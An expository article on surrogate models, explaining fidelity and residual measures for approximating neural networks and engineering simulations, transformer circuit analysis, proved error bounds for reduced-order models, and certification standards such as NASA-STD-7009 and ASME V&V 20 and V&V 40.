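# Surrogate models that explain neural networks: how closely they match, what they leave out, and what can be proved

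## What is a surrogate model, and what do fidelity and residual mean?

A surrogate model is a simpler model that stands in for a more complicated one, called the target model. The target might be a computer simulation of the air flowing around a wing, or it might be a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers have used surrogates for decades, and also call them metamodels, emulators or response surfaces. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, build them too. In both fields, people study the surrogate to draw conclusions about the target, and those conclusions are only as good as the match between the two.

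Write $f$ for the target model, $g$ for the surrogate and $x$ for an input. The residual at $x$ is

$$r(x) = f(x) - g(x),$$

the part of the target's output that the surrogate does not reproduce. If a simulation gives a drag of 100 newtons for some wing shape and the surrogate gives 97, the residual is 3 newtons. Where the output is a list of numbers, the residual is a list of the same length.

### Too slow to run, or too hard to understand

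Engineers build surrogates because simulations are slow. One run can take hours, and a search for the best wing shape may need thousands of runs. Engineers usually run the simulation on a limited set of inputs and fit a faster function to the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. The function is often a Gaussian process (a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction), a collection of decision trees, or a neural network. Engineers don't require the function to be readable, and it usually isn't. Palar and colleagues consider this the main drawback of such surrogates, because they add a layer of complexity to a simulation that was already hard to understand. Engineers can also reduce the simulation's own equations to a few degrees of freedom, which gives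 a reduced-order model.

Interpretability researchers use surrogates because nobody can tell from a trained network's weights why it answered as it did. The surrogate therefore has to come from a class of models that a person can follow, such as short decision trees or linear formulas. Its speed is mostly unimportant, since the network already answers quickly. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the standard justification, which is that people may interpret the surrogate in place of the black box (a model whose workings its users cannot follow) if the two are similar enough. There is no agreed number for how similar is enough.

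There is also a trade-off between readability and accuracy. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) formulates it as choosing, from the allowed surrogates, the $g$ that minimises its misfit on a set of uses $U$ plus $\lambda$ times its complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. A large $\lambda$ gives a short explanation that fits badly, while a small $\lambda$ gives a good fit that may be nearly as hard to read as the original model.

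An engineer who doubts a surrogate's prediction for a promising design can check it by running the simulation. An interpretability researcher can also run the network on any input and compare its output with the surrogate's, but she wants to know why the network produced that output, and running it doesn't tell her. A surrogate could match every output she checks and still give a wrong account of how the network got there.

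### What a fidelity claim has to state

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the target, by a stated measure on stated inputs. "The surrogate has 95% fidelity" is therefore incomplete without the quantity compared, the inputs, the measure, and whether the match was estimated from samples or proved.

Papers also differ on whether higher or lower fidelity is better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average loss between the surrogate's predictions and the target's, so, in the paper's words, "somewhat paradoxically, lower fidelity is better". In most other works, higher fidelity is better.

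The quantity is usually the target's final output, though it can be something inside the target. Most importantly, the comparison is with the target, not the world. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), for instance, defines a surrogate's accuracy as how well it predicts the black box's output, whether or not that output is right. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers and found that a surrogate could match its network closely but still miss whatever made the network a better predictor than simpler models. In several cases, the high-fidelity surrogate predicted the data worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

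Engineers sometimes want to compare a surrogate with real-world data instead of with the model it approximates. *Reduced-Order Surrogates for Forced Flexible Mesh Coastal-Ocean Models* (2026) compares both a physics simulation and its surrogate with measurements at observation stations, and reports how much larger the surrogate's error is. Keeping 90% of the simulation's skill means that the error increases by less than 10%. This comparison suits forecasters, who have no use for a surrogate that copies the simulation's mistakes exactly, but it would be wrong for auditing a neural network, because the network's mistakes are part of what the audit examines.

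The same surrogate can score higher or lower depending on the choice of inputs. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how well two kinds of readable surrogate, sparse decision trees and generalised additive models (sums of one curve per variable), matched a black box in different subgroups of the data. The accuracy gaps ranged from 0 to 13.5%, and gaps remained when the black box was trained on equal numbers of examples from each subgroup. A single average over all the data would have hidden them. Narrowing the range of inputs can raise the score, because a straight line that fits a curve badly overall can fit a short stretch of it well. For such local surrogates, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends that authors report how they drew the neighbourhood and what fraction of test cases had an acceptable fit.

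As for the warrant, nearly everyone samples. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes common practice in that branch of engineering as a set of heuristic error measures, which practitioners compute at individual points, preferably on test data that played no part in fitting the surrogate. Sampling gives an estimate. An error bound is a proved upper limit, a statement of the form

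$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a stated set.}$$

The strictest version requires $\varepsilon = 0$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the term "faithful surrogates" only for models that reproduce the target exactly over the whole domain of interest, and contrasts them with surrogates that have only empirical fidelity. The difficulty of enforcing exact equality depends strongly on the types of model involved.

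*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper which argues that explanations of neural networks simply are surrogate models, puts most of this into one formula. Its title recalls a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The target is a system $\mathfrak{C}$, and a query $q$ is any well-defined question about it, including what its output would be if somebody forced an internal value to change. The explanation $e$ gives an answer $S_e(q)$. Its expected error is

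$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the queries come and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. Both are choices of the researcher, and different choices can favour different explanations. $L_\mu$ is also an average, which nobody can compute over all queries, so in practice researchers estimate it from a finite sample.

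### The basic measures

For a target that sorts inputs into classes, the simplest measure is the rate of agreement, the share of inputs on which $f$ and $g$ give the same answer. For numerical outputs, two answers can count as the same if they differ by less than some tolerance.

The commonest measure for numerical outputs is $R^2$, the coefficient of determination. Over test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $\bar f$ the average of the target's outputs,

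$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\big)^2}.$$

The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained, so $R^2$ and that fraction add up to 1. An $R^2$ of 1 means the surrogate matches the target perfectly on the tested inputs. An $R^2$ of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the target's average, and *Geometry-Aware Smoothing Selection for Noisy Scattered Surface Reconstruction* (2026) classes anything below 0 as a predictive failure. The denominator measures how much the target varies, so $R^2$ rises when the target varies more, even if the residuals stay the same.

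Two other measures of the residuals are in the same units as the output. The mean absolute error is the average size of the residuals. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared residual, which gives large residuals more weight. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes the root-mean-square error as the average magnitude of the residuals, but strictly that is the mean absolute error, and the two can differ a lot.

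Many networks output a list of probabilities, for example over the possible next words of a text. For these the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the target gives probabilities $p_i$ and the surrogate $q_i$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's probabilities and the surrogate's is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the target gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, while the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The two models agree perfectly on the most likely word, but the divergence is about 0.23 (in natural logarithms). Swapping the two sets gives about 0.31, so an author has to state the direction of the comparison.

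The last measure is the worst-case error, the largest value of $|f(x) - g(x)|$ over every input in the stated set. It is easily confused with the largest error found in a test. *Surrogate Models for Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (2021), for example, reports a maximum absolute error over freshly generated test points, but the worst-case error can be larger by any amount.

### A surrogate with a hole in it

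Let the target be $f(x) = x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, except on an interval of width 0.001 near the middle, where $f(x) = x + 1$. The surrogate $g(x) = x$ is exactly right on 99.9% of inputs. On the rest it is wrong by 1, an error as large as the surrogate's range.

With all inputs equally likely, the mean squared residual is 0.001. The variance of $f$ is about 0.0843, nearly all of it from the straight line. The fraction of variance unexplained is therefore 0.001/0.0843, or about 0.012, and $R^2$ is about 0.988.

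Suppose a tester does not know the formula for $f$ and tries 1,000 random inputs. Each input misses the interval with probability 0.999, so all of them miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. If they all miss, every measure comes out perfect.

| Measure | True value | Value from 1,000 tests that all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of agreement (within 0.01) | 99.9% | 100% |
| $R^2$ | 0.988 | 1 |
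| Mean absolute error | 0.001 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.032 | 0 |
| Worst-case error | 1 | 0 |

The other 63% of the time, at least one test lands in the interval. A tester who looks at the individual residuals will then notice a large error, while one who reports only $R^2$ will typically get a value close to 0.99 and overlook it. A narrower interval makes the error harder to detect. At a width of one millionth, $R^2$ rises to 0.99999, a thousand tests all miss the interval with probability 99.9%, and the worst-case error is still 1.

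If the surrogate were wrong on more than about 0.3% of inputs, the chance of it passing all 1,000 tests would be below 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the bad region is smaller than that. This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and it doesn't limit how large the errors can be. If somebody deliberately picks inputs from inside the interval, the same surrogate has an $R^2$ of about minus 12 million.

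To prove a bound, the tester needs to know something about $f$ besides its values at the test points. Suppose she knew that the residual changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in $x$. She could then space 1,000 tests evenly, so that no input is more than 0.0005 from a test. If the residual were zero at every test, this would prove that the error never exceeds $0.0005L$. No such $L$ exists for the $f in this example, because $f$ jumps. More tests of the surrogate cannot show whether a real target has a property that allows such a proof.

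### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks that interpretability researchers now try to explain are language models with an architecture called the transformer. The account here follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) but leaves out some rescaling steps.

The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron). If $x$ is the collection of vectors that enters a block, then

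$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x'),$$

and $x''$ goes on to the next block. The attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP layer works on each position separately. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate values that the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over.

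Each layer adds its output to a running total that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It does no processing itself, so they think of it as the channel through which layers communicate. The name comes from residual networks, an earlier design that also uses addition in this way. The residual stream is part of the target and is unrelated to the residual $f - g$, which exists only once there is a surrogate to subtract. Both terms apply when researchers build surrogates for the activations in the residual stream, because those surrogates have residuals.

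Because the layers' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one contribution and see how the output changes, which is called ablation. She replaces a component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. The last of these is usually called patching. For example, she could run the prompt "The capital of France is" and patch in one attention head's activation from the same prompt about Italy. If the model's answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that head probably carries information about which country the prompt names.

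A circuit is a subset of the network's components that a researcher claims is responsible for a given behaviour. It is also a surrogate, where $g$ is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated. Other surrogates replace activations with sums of learned directions (sparse autoencoders) or replace whole MLP layers with more readable ones (transcoders). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the usual test of a circuit as ablating the rest of the network and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. The result depends on the ablation method, since replacing activations with zeros gives a different surrogate from replacing them with averages, even for the same circuit. Redundancy also affects the result. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so a component can matter on an ordinary run and still make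 no difference when removed.

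## How do engineers bound the error of a reduced-order model?

Engineers can often prove an error bound because they know the equations the simulation solves, such as those for heat flow, elasticity or the motion of air. They can put the surrogate's answer into those equations and compute how far it is from satisfying them. For some kinds of equation, a three-line proof turns this amount into a limit on the error, so engineers don't need to run the full simulation. The method suits reduced-order models best, since they are derived from the simulation's own equations.

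### Projection

Take a square block made of nine materials, heated along the bottom edge and cooled along the top. To simulate its temperature, a computer divides the block into small triangles and solves for the temperature at the $n$ corners. The equations have the form

$$A(\mu)\,u = b(\mu),$$

where $u$ holds the $n$ temperatures and $\mu$ lists the parameters, here the nine conductivities. In large simulations $n$ can run into the millions.

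*Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (Rozza, Hess and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to shrink the problem, called proper orthogonal decomposition. The engineer first solves the full equations at a limited number of parameter values. Each solution is called a snapshot. Snapshots tend to resemble one another, so a few directions in the $n$-dimensional space account for nearly all of them. The engineer finds these directions with a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that ranks directions by how much they contribute to the snapshots. She then keeps the first $p$ directions, often choosing $p$ so that their singular values add up to 99% or 99.99% of the total.

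That percentage describes only the snapshots. The solution at a parameter value unlike any she tried could depend on a direction she threw away. The greedy algorithm, an alternative that Rozza and colleagues also describe, makes this less likely. It starts from one snapshot, estimates the reduced model's error over a long list of candidate parameter values, solves the full equations where the estimate is largest, and repeats until every estimate is below a tolerance. It therefore needs an error estimate that takes much less computation than a full solution.

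The last step is to solve the equations using only the chosen directions. Let $V$ be the matrix with those $p$ directions as its columns, and write the reduced solution as $Vc$, with $p$ unknown coefficients in $c$. In general no $c$ satisfies all $n$ equations. Projection asks only that the part left over has no component along the chosen directions:

$$V^{\mathsf T}\big(b - AVc\big) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (V^{\mathsf T}AV)\,c = V^{\mathsf T}b.$$

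These are $p$ equations in $p$ unknowns. For the block, $A(\mu)$ is a sum of nine fixed matrices, each multiplied by one conductivity. The engineer can therefore compute the nine small matrices $V^{\mathsf T}A_qV$ once, then multiply them by the conductivities of each new design and add them up. Engineers call the slow preparation the offline stage and the fast use the online stage.

### The bound and a worked example

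The error of the reduced solution is $e = u - Vc$, which nobody can compute without the full solution $u$. The equation residual is

$$r = b - AVc,$$

which needs only the reduced solution and the equations. The two are linked, because $Ae = Au - AVc = b - AVc = r$.

Suppose that the problem is coercive, which means that there is a number $\alpha > 0$ with $w^{\mathsf T}Aw \ge \alpha\|w\|^2$ for every vector $w$. For a symmetric matrix, the largest such $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue. It is the stability constant of the problem, and a large value means that any sizeable change in the solution disturbs the equations noticeably. Putting $w = e$ gives

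$$\alpha\|e\|^2 \;\le\; e^{\mathsf T}Ae \;=\; e^{\mathsf T}r \;\le\; \|e\|\,\|r\|, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \|e\| \le \frac{\|r\|}{\alpha}.$$

The second inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The same argument appears in *Offline-Enhanced Reduced Basis Method through adaptive construction of the Surrogate Parameter Domain* (2017) for functions instead of vectors. If the engineer doesn't know $\alpha$ exactly, any proved lower bound on it also works, but it gives a larger error bound.

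Here is the smallest possible example. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that the true solution is $(1, 2)$. The reduced model may use only multiples of $(1,1)$. Projection gives $3c = 4$, and the reduced solution is $(1.333, 1.333)$. Its equation residual is $(2 - 2.667,\; 2 - 1.333) = (-0.667, 0.667)$, with norm 0.943. The smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is 1, so the error is at most 0.943.

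In this example we can compute the true error, which is $(-0.333, 0.667)$, with norm 0.745. The ratio of the bound to this norm, called the effectivity, is about 1.26. An effectivity below 1 would mean the bound had failed, and a very large one would make the bound useless in practice. The effectivity cannot exceed $\gamma/\alpha$, where $\gamma$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, because $\|r\| = \|Ae\| \le \gamma\|e\|$. Here that limit is 2.

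Engineers compute a new error bound for each parameter value at which they use the model. A reduced-order model might be inaccurate in a narrow region between its snapshots, and random tests could miss that region. If someone later ran the model there, the bound would be at least as large as the error, so it would reveal the problem. A measure averaged over a test set provides no such bound for untested parameter values.

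### What has to be in place

To derive the error bound, engineers need equations for the target, a residual of those equations that they can compute, and a lower bound on the stability constant, none of which is guaranteed to be available.

To compute a residual, an engineer needs the equations and a surrogate whose answer can be substituted into them. A statistical fit that predicts only the drag on a wing doesn't work, because the equations require the flow, and drag alone doesn't determine it. A trained neural network is a difficult target for a different reason. Its output $y$ satisfies the equation $y = f(x)$, but substituting a surrogate's answer into that equation requires running the network, and the residual is then the error itself.

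The equation residual has $n$ entries, so the time needed to compute it directly depends on the size of the full simulation. *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations* (2014) stresses that the online computing time must not depend on that size. Engineers usually solve this by expanding $\|r\|^2$ into a sum of terms that they can prepare offline. When the residual is small, however, the expansion subtracts nearly equal numbers, and rounding errors swamp the result. The proof does not account for these errors because it assumes exact arithmetic.

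The stability constant is usually the hardest of the three. For the heated block, it is enough to take the lowest of the nine conductivities. *Data-driven reduced-order models for the radiative transfer equation* (2026) treats another favourable case, the passage of radiation through a material that scatters and absorbs it. Let $\kappa < 1$ be the largest share of the interaction that is due to scattering, which one can read off the material's properties. The error then lies between two computable limits,

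$$\frac{\|r\|}{1+\kappa} \;\le\; \|e\| \;\le\; \frac{\|r\|}{1-\kappa}.$$

The upper limit is 3 times the lower one at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 199 times the lower one at $\kappa = 0.99$, when the material scatters almost everything. The limits can therefore be far apart even when the constant is known exactly.

Most problems have no such formula. *A Tree-Based Localized Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Parabolic PDEs* (2026), which covers time-dependent problems, notes that engineers generally have to find the lower bound numerically. One way is the successive constraint method, which *Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation* (2018) uses for elasticity problems. After a lot of initial computation, the method obtains lower bounds at new parameter values by solving small optimisation problems.

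The standard bound compares the reduced model with the full simulation, which is itself an approximation on a mesh. A reduced model could therefore match a coarse simulation perfectly and still be far from the exact solution of the equations. Ruel, Chamoin and colleagues (2026) address this problem for diffusion in thin plates in *Certification of PGD reduced-order models with separated spatial variables*. Their reduced model builds the solution from products of simpler functions, each depending on only some of the spatial coordinates. They derive a guaranteed estimate of the global error and use it to decide how fine the mesh should be and how many products to include. Comparison with experiments is still needed to check whether the equations describe the real plate.

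### Why the bounds grow loose

If the engineer in the two-by-two example could prove only that $\alpha \ge 0.1$, her bound would be 9.43, more than twelve times the true error. Nothing about the reduced model would have changed. *A Least-Squares Finite Element Reduced Basis Method* (2020) calls a bound of this type "extremely pessimistic" when the constant is small, and describes small constants as common. The remedy there is to compute an approximation $\hat e$ of the error first. In the notation used here, what remains satisfies $A(e - \hat e) = r - A\hat e$, so

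$$\|e\| \;\le\; \|\hat e\| + \frac{\|r - A\hat e\|}{\alpha}.$$

If $\hat e$ is any good, the small constant divides a much smaller number. The cost is a second approximate solution.

For some problems, engineers can also bound the error without the constant. The temperature in the block minimises a kind of energy, and a matching maximisation problem, called the dual, has the same optimal value. *Primal-Dual Reduced Basis Methods for Convex Minimization Variational Problems* (2018) approximates the solutions of both. The gap between the two approximate values is a guaranteed bound on the error, but the engineer again has to reduce two problems instead of one.

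For problems that aren't coercive, the error bound uses a weaker stability constant, called the inf-sup constant. For a matrix $A$, this is the smallest factor by which $A$ can multiply a vector's length. As a structure's vibration frequency approaches one of its natural frequencies, this factor approaches zero and the bound grows without limit.

Time adds a further difficulty. Suppose that the simulation advances a state by multiplying it by a matrix $S$ at each step and adding the effect of the inputs. The error after $k$ steps then satisfies

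$$\|e_k\| \;\le\; \|S^k\|\,\|e_0\| + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\|S^{k-j}\|\,\|r_j\|,$$

where $r_j$ is the equation residual of step $j$. In a stable problem where no power of $S$ stretches a vector, an equation residual of 0.001 at each of 500 steps can give a bound of 0.5. The true error may be far smaller, since errors at different steps can cancel or die away, but the sum takes no account of this. If disturbances instead grow by 5% per step, an equation residual from the first step can enter with a factor of about $1.05^{500}$, or 40 billion.

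For nonlinear equations, one number $\alpha$ no longer describes the whole problem, because stability depends on the solution. A typical proof assumes that the rates of change at any two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If the equation residual never exceeds $\rho$ and the initial error is zero, the error at time $T$ is at most $\rho\,(e^{LT} - 1)/L$. With $L = 1$ and $T = 10$, that is about 22,000 times $\rho$. *Certified Reduced-Order Surrogates and Stability Margins in Viscous Incompressible Flow* (2026) derives a bound for flows such as water in a pipe. The reduced model must first respect the flow's energy balance, which limits how large the solution can become. The paper then uses that limit to compute a constant similar to $L$. It keeps these two steps separate because a reduced model whose solution stays bounded may still be wrong.

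Crude inequalities cause only part of this growth. In a chaotic flow, two nearly identical states separate exponentially, so no valid bound on the error in the state can stay small for long. An engineer might still be able to bound the error in an average over time, such as mean drag, but that needs a different argument from the one above.

### Statistical models of the error

A bound that is a thousand times too large may still be a useful indicator if it is large where the error is large. The simplest way to use such a bound is to rescale it. *A reduced-order model for parametrized Optimal Transport problems* (2026) concerns the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another, and one of its proved bounds was several orders of magnitude above the true error. The paper computes the ratio of true error to estimate at a set of training parameters and multiplies new estimates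 by the largest, smallest or average ratio. The corrected estimates are much closer to the true error, but they are no longer bounds, because a new parameter value could have a higher ratio than any in the training set.

Drohmann and Carlberg (2014), in *The ROMES Method for Statistical Modeling of Reduced-Order-Model Error*, fit a full statistical model of the error instead. ROMES, short for reduced-order-model error surrogates, uses a Gaussian process to predict the logarithm of the error from the logarithm of the equation residual's norm. It doesn't need the stability constant, and it gives a range of plausible errors for each new case.

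Drohmann and Carlberg tested ROMES on the block of nine materials, with conductivities between 0.1 and 10. The full simulation had about 10,000 unknowns and the reduced model had 11. They computed the true error at 2,000 random parameter values, trained on up to 100 of them and checked the predictions on the other 1,900. About 20 training points were enough. The proved bound had effectivities of roughly one to eight (the paper's conclusion puts the average close to ten), whereas the ROMES estimate had an average effectivity of almost exactly 1. An average of 1 means that the estimate is too low about half the time, so they also built a version designed to exceed the error in 90% of cases. The share of cases in which it did so approached 90% as the training set grew.

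The prediction can also correct the reduced model's output. For the total temperature along the heated edge, the error after correction averaged about 0.2 times the original error. The paper calls this nearly an order of magnitude, but it is a factor of five. Predicting the error directly from the nine conductivities failed, and correcting with those predictions often made the output worse. The error is zero at the snapshots and rises quickly between them, so it varies too much across the nine-dimensional space for 100 points to capture. The equation residual instead condenses the relevant information into a single number.

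ROMES did less well at stating its own uncertainty in a harder test, which predicted the temperature at two individual points. Here the indicator was the equation residual weighted by how strongly each part of it affects the temperature in question. With the best version of this indicator, the correction reduced the error by two orders of magnitude. But the intervals were too narrow where it mattered most, as the results on 400 fresh parameter values show:

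| Stated coverage of the interval | Observed, first point | Observed, second point |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 90% | 86% | 92% |
| 95% | 89% | 93% |
| 98% | 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 91% | 96% |

At the first point, errors fell outside the 99% interval about nine times as often as they should have. Coverage for this interval was 92% with 53 training points and 91% with 100, which doesn't support Drohmann and Carlberg's view that the results are quite good and apparently converging to the right values. A Gaussian process assumes a particular shape for the distribution of errors, which can fit most errors well but still understate the rare large ones.

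Pagani, Manzoni and Carlberg later modeled the error of the entire solution in *Statistical closure modeling for reduced-order models of stationary systems* (2019), so that engineers don't have to train a new error model for each new quantity of interest. They report that the correction improved accuracy by an order of magnitude in linear and nonlinear problems that don't change over time. For decisions that require a guarantee that a quantity stays below a threshold, they still point to deterministic bounds.

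### When the equations are locked inside the solver

Commercial simulation software often gives users solutions without access to $A$ or $b$. *Probabilistic error estimation for non-intrusive reduced models learned from data* (Uy and Peherstorfer, 2020) shows how to recover an error bound without this access for linear problems of the heat-flow type with time-dependent inputs.

The engineer chooses her directions from snapshots as before. She then starts the solver from a state inside the reduced space, runs it for one time step, projects the result back into the reduced space, and restarts the solver from the projected state. Repeating this gives exactly the sequence of states that the projected model would produce, so a least-squares fit to enough varied data recovers that model without error. The equation residual is the part that the projection removes at each step. Its squared norm is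 a quadratic function of the reduced state and the inputs, and she can recover the coefficients with a second fit. With eight directions and one input, the second fit needs at least 45 time steps of data.

The factors $\|S^j\|$ in the bound for time-dependent problems still have to be estimated. The engineer starts the solver from 25 random vectors, with all inputs set to zero, and records the largest norm at each step. A random vector whose component along the most amplified direction is at least 1 in absolute value will produce a norm of at least $\|S^j\|$. With normally distributed entries, a single vector fails this condition with probability 0.683. All 25 fail with probability $0.683^{25}$, about 0.00007, and the chance that this happens at any of 500 steps is at most 500 times that, or 3.6%.

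Uy and Peherstorfer tested this on the heat equation for a rod, with 133 unknowns, 500 time steps and up to eight directions. The learned model and its equation residuals matched those from ordinary projection up to numerical error. The probabilistic estimate stayed above the true error and had the same order of magnitude as the estimate that uses the hidden matrices. The probabilistic estimate is also loose because it uses the same sum over time steps.

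The probability in the 96.4% guarantee concerns only the random vectors drawn during preparation. If that draw succeeded, the bound holds for every later input over the 500 steps, including inputs chosen to make the model fail. A ROMES interval with the same percentage, by contrast, depends on new cases resembling the training cases.

The method requires a solver that accepts any starting state, so a fixed archive of past runs isn't enough. The target must also be linear. A poor fit to the training data would reveal a nonlinear target there, but a perfect fit would not prove that the material behaves the same way at higher temperatures, so the engineer has to know that from the physics.

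## How do certifying bodies decide that a surrogate is good enough?

An error bound for a reduced-order model limits how far the model can be from the full simulation. But a regulator approving a heart valve or an aircraft seat cares about the real object, which the simulation may describe badly. Standards bodies have the manufacturer state which decision the model will inform, and they expect more evidence where a wrong answer could do more harm. They have not set a single accuracy that every model must reach.

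### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Verification means checking that the computer solves the chosen equations correctly. Validation means checking that those equations describe reality closely enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off the answer could be, given imprecise inputs, numerical error and other known sources of uncertainty.

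NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current edition of NASA-STD-7009, separates two kinds of verification. Code verification checks for programming mistakes by testing individual units and the whole program. Solution verification checks for numerical errors, such as those from a mesh that is too coarse. Suppose an engineer refines the mesh around a wing twice and the computed drag goes from 110 to 104 to 102.5 newtons. The values seem to be settling at 102, so she can estimate the remaining numerical error at about 0.5 newtons. If a wind tunnel then measures 100 newtons, further refinement won't close the gap, because the rest of the difference comes from the equations, the inputs or the measurement.

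Uncertainty quantification also misses effects that nobody thought to put in the equations. For its top level, NASA asks for a statistical analysis of the output after the analyst has traced all known sources of uncertainty through the model, and an overlooked effect isn't a known source. Of the three activities, only comparison with measurements is likely to reveal it.

Surrogates complicate validation because they can be compared with either the simulation or the real world. NASA accepts either and grades validation from 0 to 4. At level 4, the model's results agree with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, for every output and across the whole range of operation. Level 3 allows a representative environment and requires only the important outputs to agree. Level 2 requires agreement only with a similar system, for some of the important outputs. At level 1, the concept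 is sound but nobody has yet compared results with data. A developer may replace the measurements with results from a more detailed model only if that model meets the conditions of the level claimed, so a surrogate that perfectly matches a level 2 simulation is still at level 2.

*A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) shows that a surrogate can match its simulation closely and still differ from physical measurements. The paper's surrogate, trained on simulated airflow at 0.70 to 0.85 times the speed of sound, has an $R^2$ against the simulation above 0.99 for lift, drag and pitching moment (the tendency of the nose to rise or drop). But its surface pressures had local errors when compared with wind-tunnel measurements. The surrogate had learned from the simulation alone, so it inherited any systematic error in the simulation. A correction based on a small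 amount of experimental data moved the predicted pressures towards the measurements and away from the simulation, so improving accuracy here required some loss of fidelity.

### The V&V 20 calculation

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard for comparing simulations of fluids and heat with experiments, called V&V 20. It dates from 2009, and ASME reaffirmed it in 2021. Let $S$ be the simulation's result and $D$ the measured value. Their difference, the comparison error, combines several errors:

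$$E = S - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{num}} + \delta_{\text{input}} - \delta_D.$$

The engineer wants to know $\delta_{\text{model}}$, the error that comes from the equations themselves. The other terms are the numerical error, the effect of wrong inputs and the error of the measurement. She doesn't know their values, but she can estimate their typical sizes, $u_{\text{num}}$, $u_{\text{input}}$ and $u_D$. If they are independent, their combined uncertainty is

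$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2},$$

and she puts the model error at $E \pm u_{\text{val}}$.

Suppose the simulation gives 102 newtons and the test gives 100, with standard deviations of 1 (numerical), 2 (inputs) and 2 (test) for the uncertainties. The comparison error is 2 and the combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 4} = 3$, so the model error is $2 \pm 3$, a range of $-1$ to 5 newtons. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range has about a 68% chance of containing the model error, and doubling its width raises that chance to about 95%.

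The range includes zero, but it also includes 5, so it doesn't show that the model is accurate. Less precise measurements widen the range, which makes it more likely to include zero. With a test uncertainty of 10, the same comparison gives $2 \pm 10.2$, and nearly any simulation would seem to agree with the test. NASA's minimum condition for a favourable comparison has this weakness because it requires only some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of model and measurement. In its handbook on applying the standard, NASA (2026) partly compensates by having teams decide which uncertainties are acceptable before they start testing.

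Now suppose the engineer uses a surrogate in place of the simulation. Its answer is $g = S - r$, where $r$ is the residual, so

$$g - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{num}} + \delta_{\text{input}} - \delta_D - r.$$

If she hasn't run the simulation at this condition, she doesn't know $r$. She can estimate its typical size, $u_{\text{sur}}$, from cases not used to train the surrogate, and add $u_{\text{sur}}^2$ under the root. Suppose the surrogate gives 103 newtons and $u_{\text{sur}}$ is 4. The comparison error is 3 and the combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 4 + 16} = 5$, so she can only estimate the error of the underlying equations as $3 \pm 5$. If $u_{\text{sur}}$ were 1, the combined uncertainty would be 3.16, hardly more than the 3 she would have without a surrogate. A surrogate's error therefore matters little until it is about as large as the other uncertainties.

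This treatment assumes that the residual at the new condition resembles those in the held-out cases. If the engineer has a proved bound $\varepsilon$ on the residual, such as the reduced-basis bound, she doesn't need this assumption, but she has to add $\varepsilon$ in full, which gives $3 \pm (3 + \varepsilon)$. Either way, the result applies only to the test condition. To extend it to another speed or wing, she has to argue that the model error there is similar.

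### How the decision sets the amount of evidence

The main standard for medical devices is ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, known as V&V 40, whose latest edition is from 2018. Under V&V 40, a model's credibility should be proportional to how much the decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences would be if the decision were wrong. Both depend on the context of use, which means the specific question the model is meant to answer and the role its answer plays in the decision.

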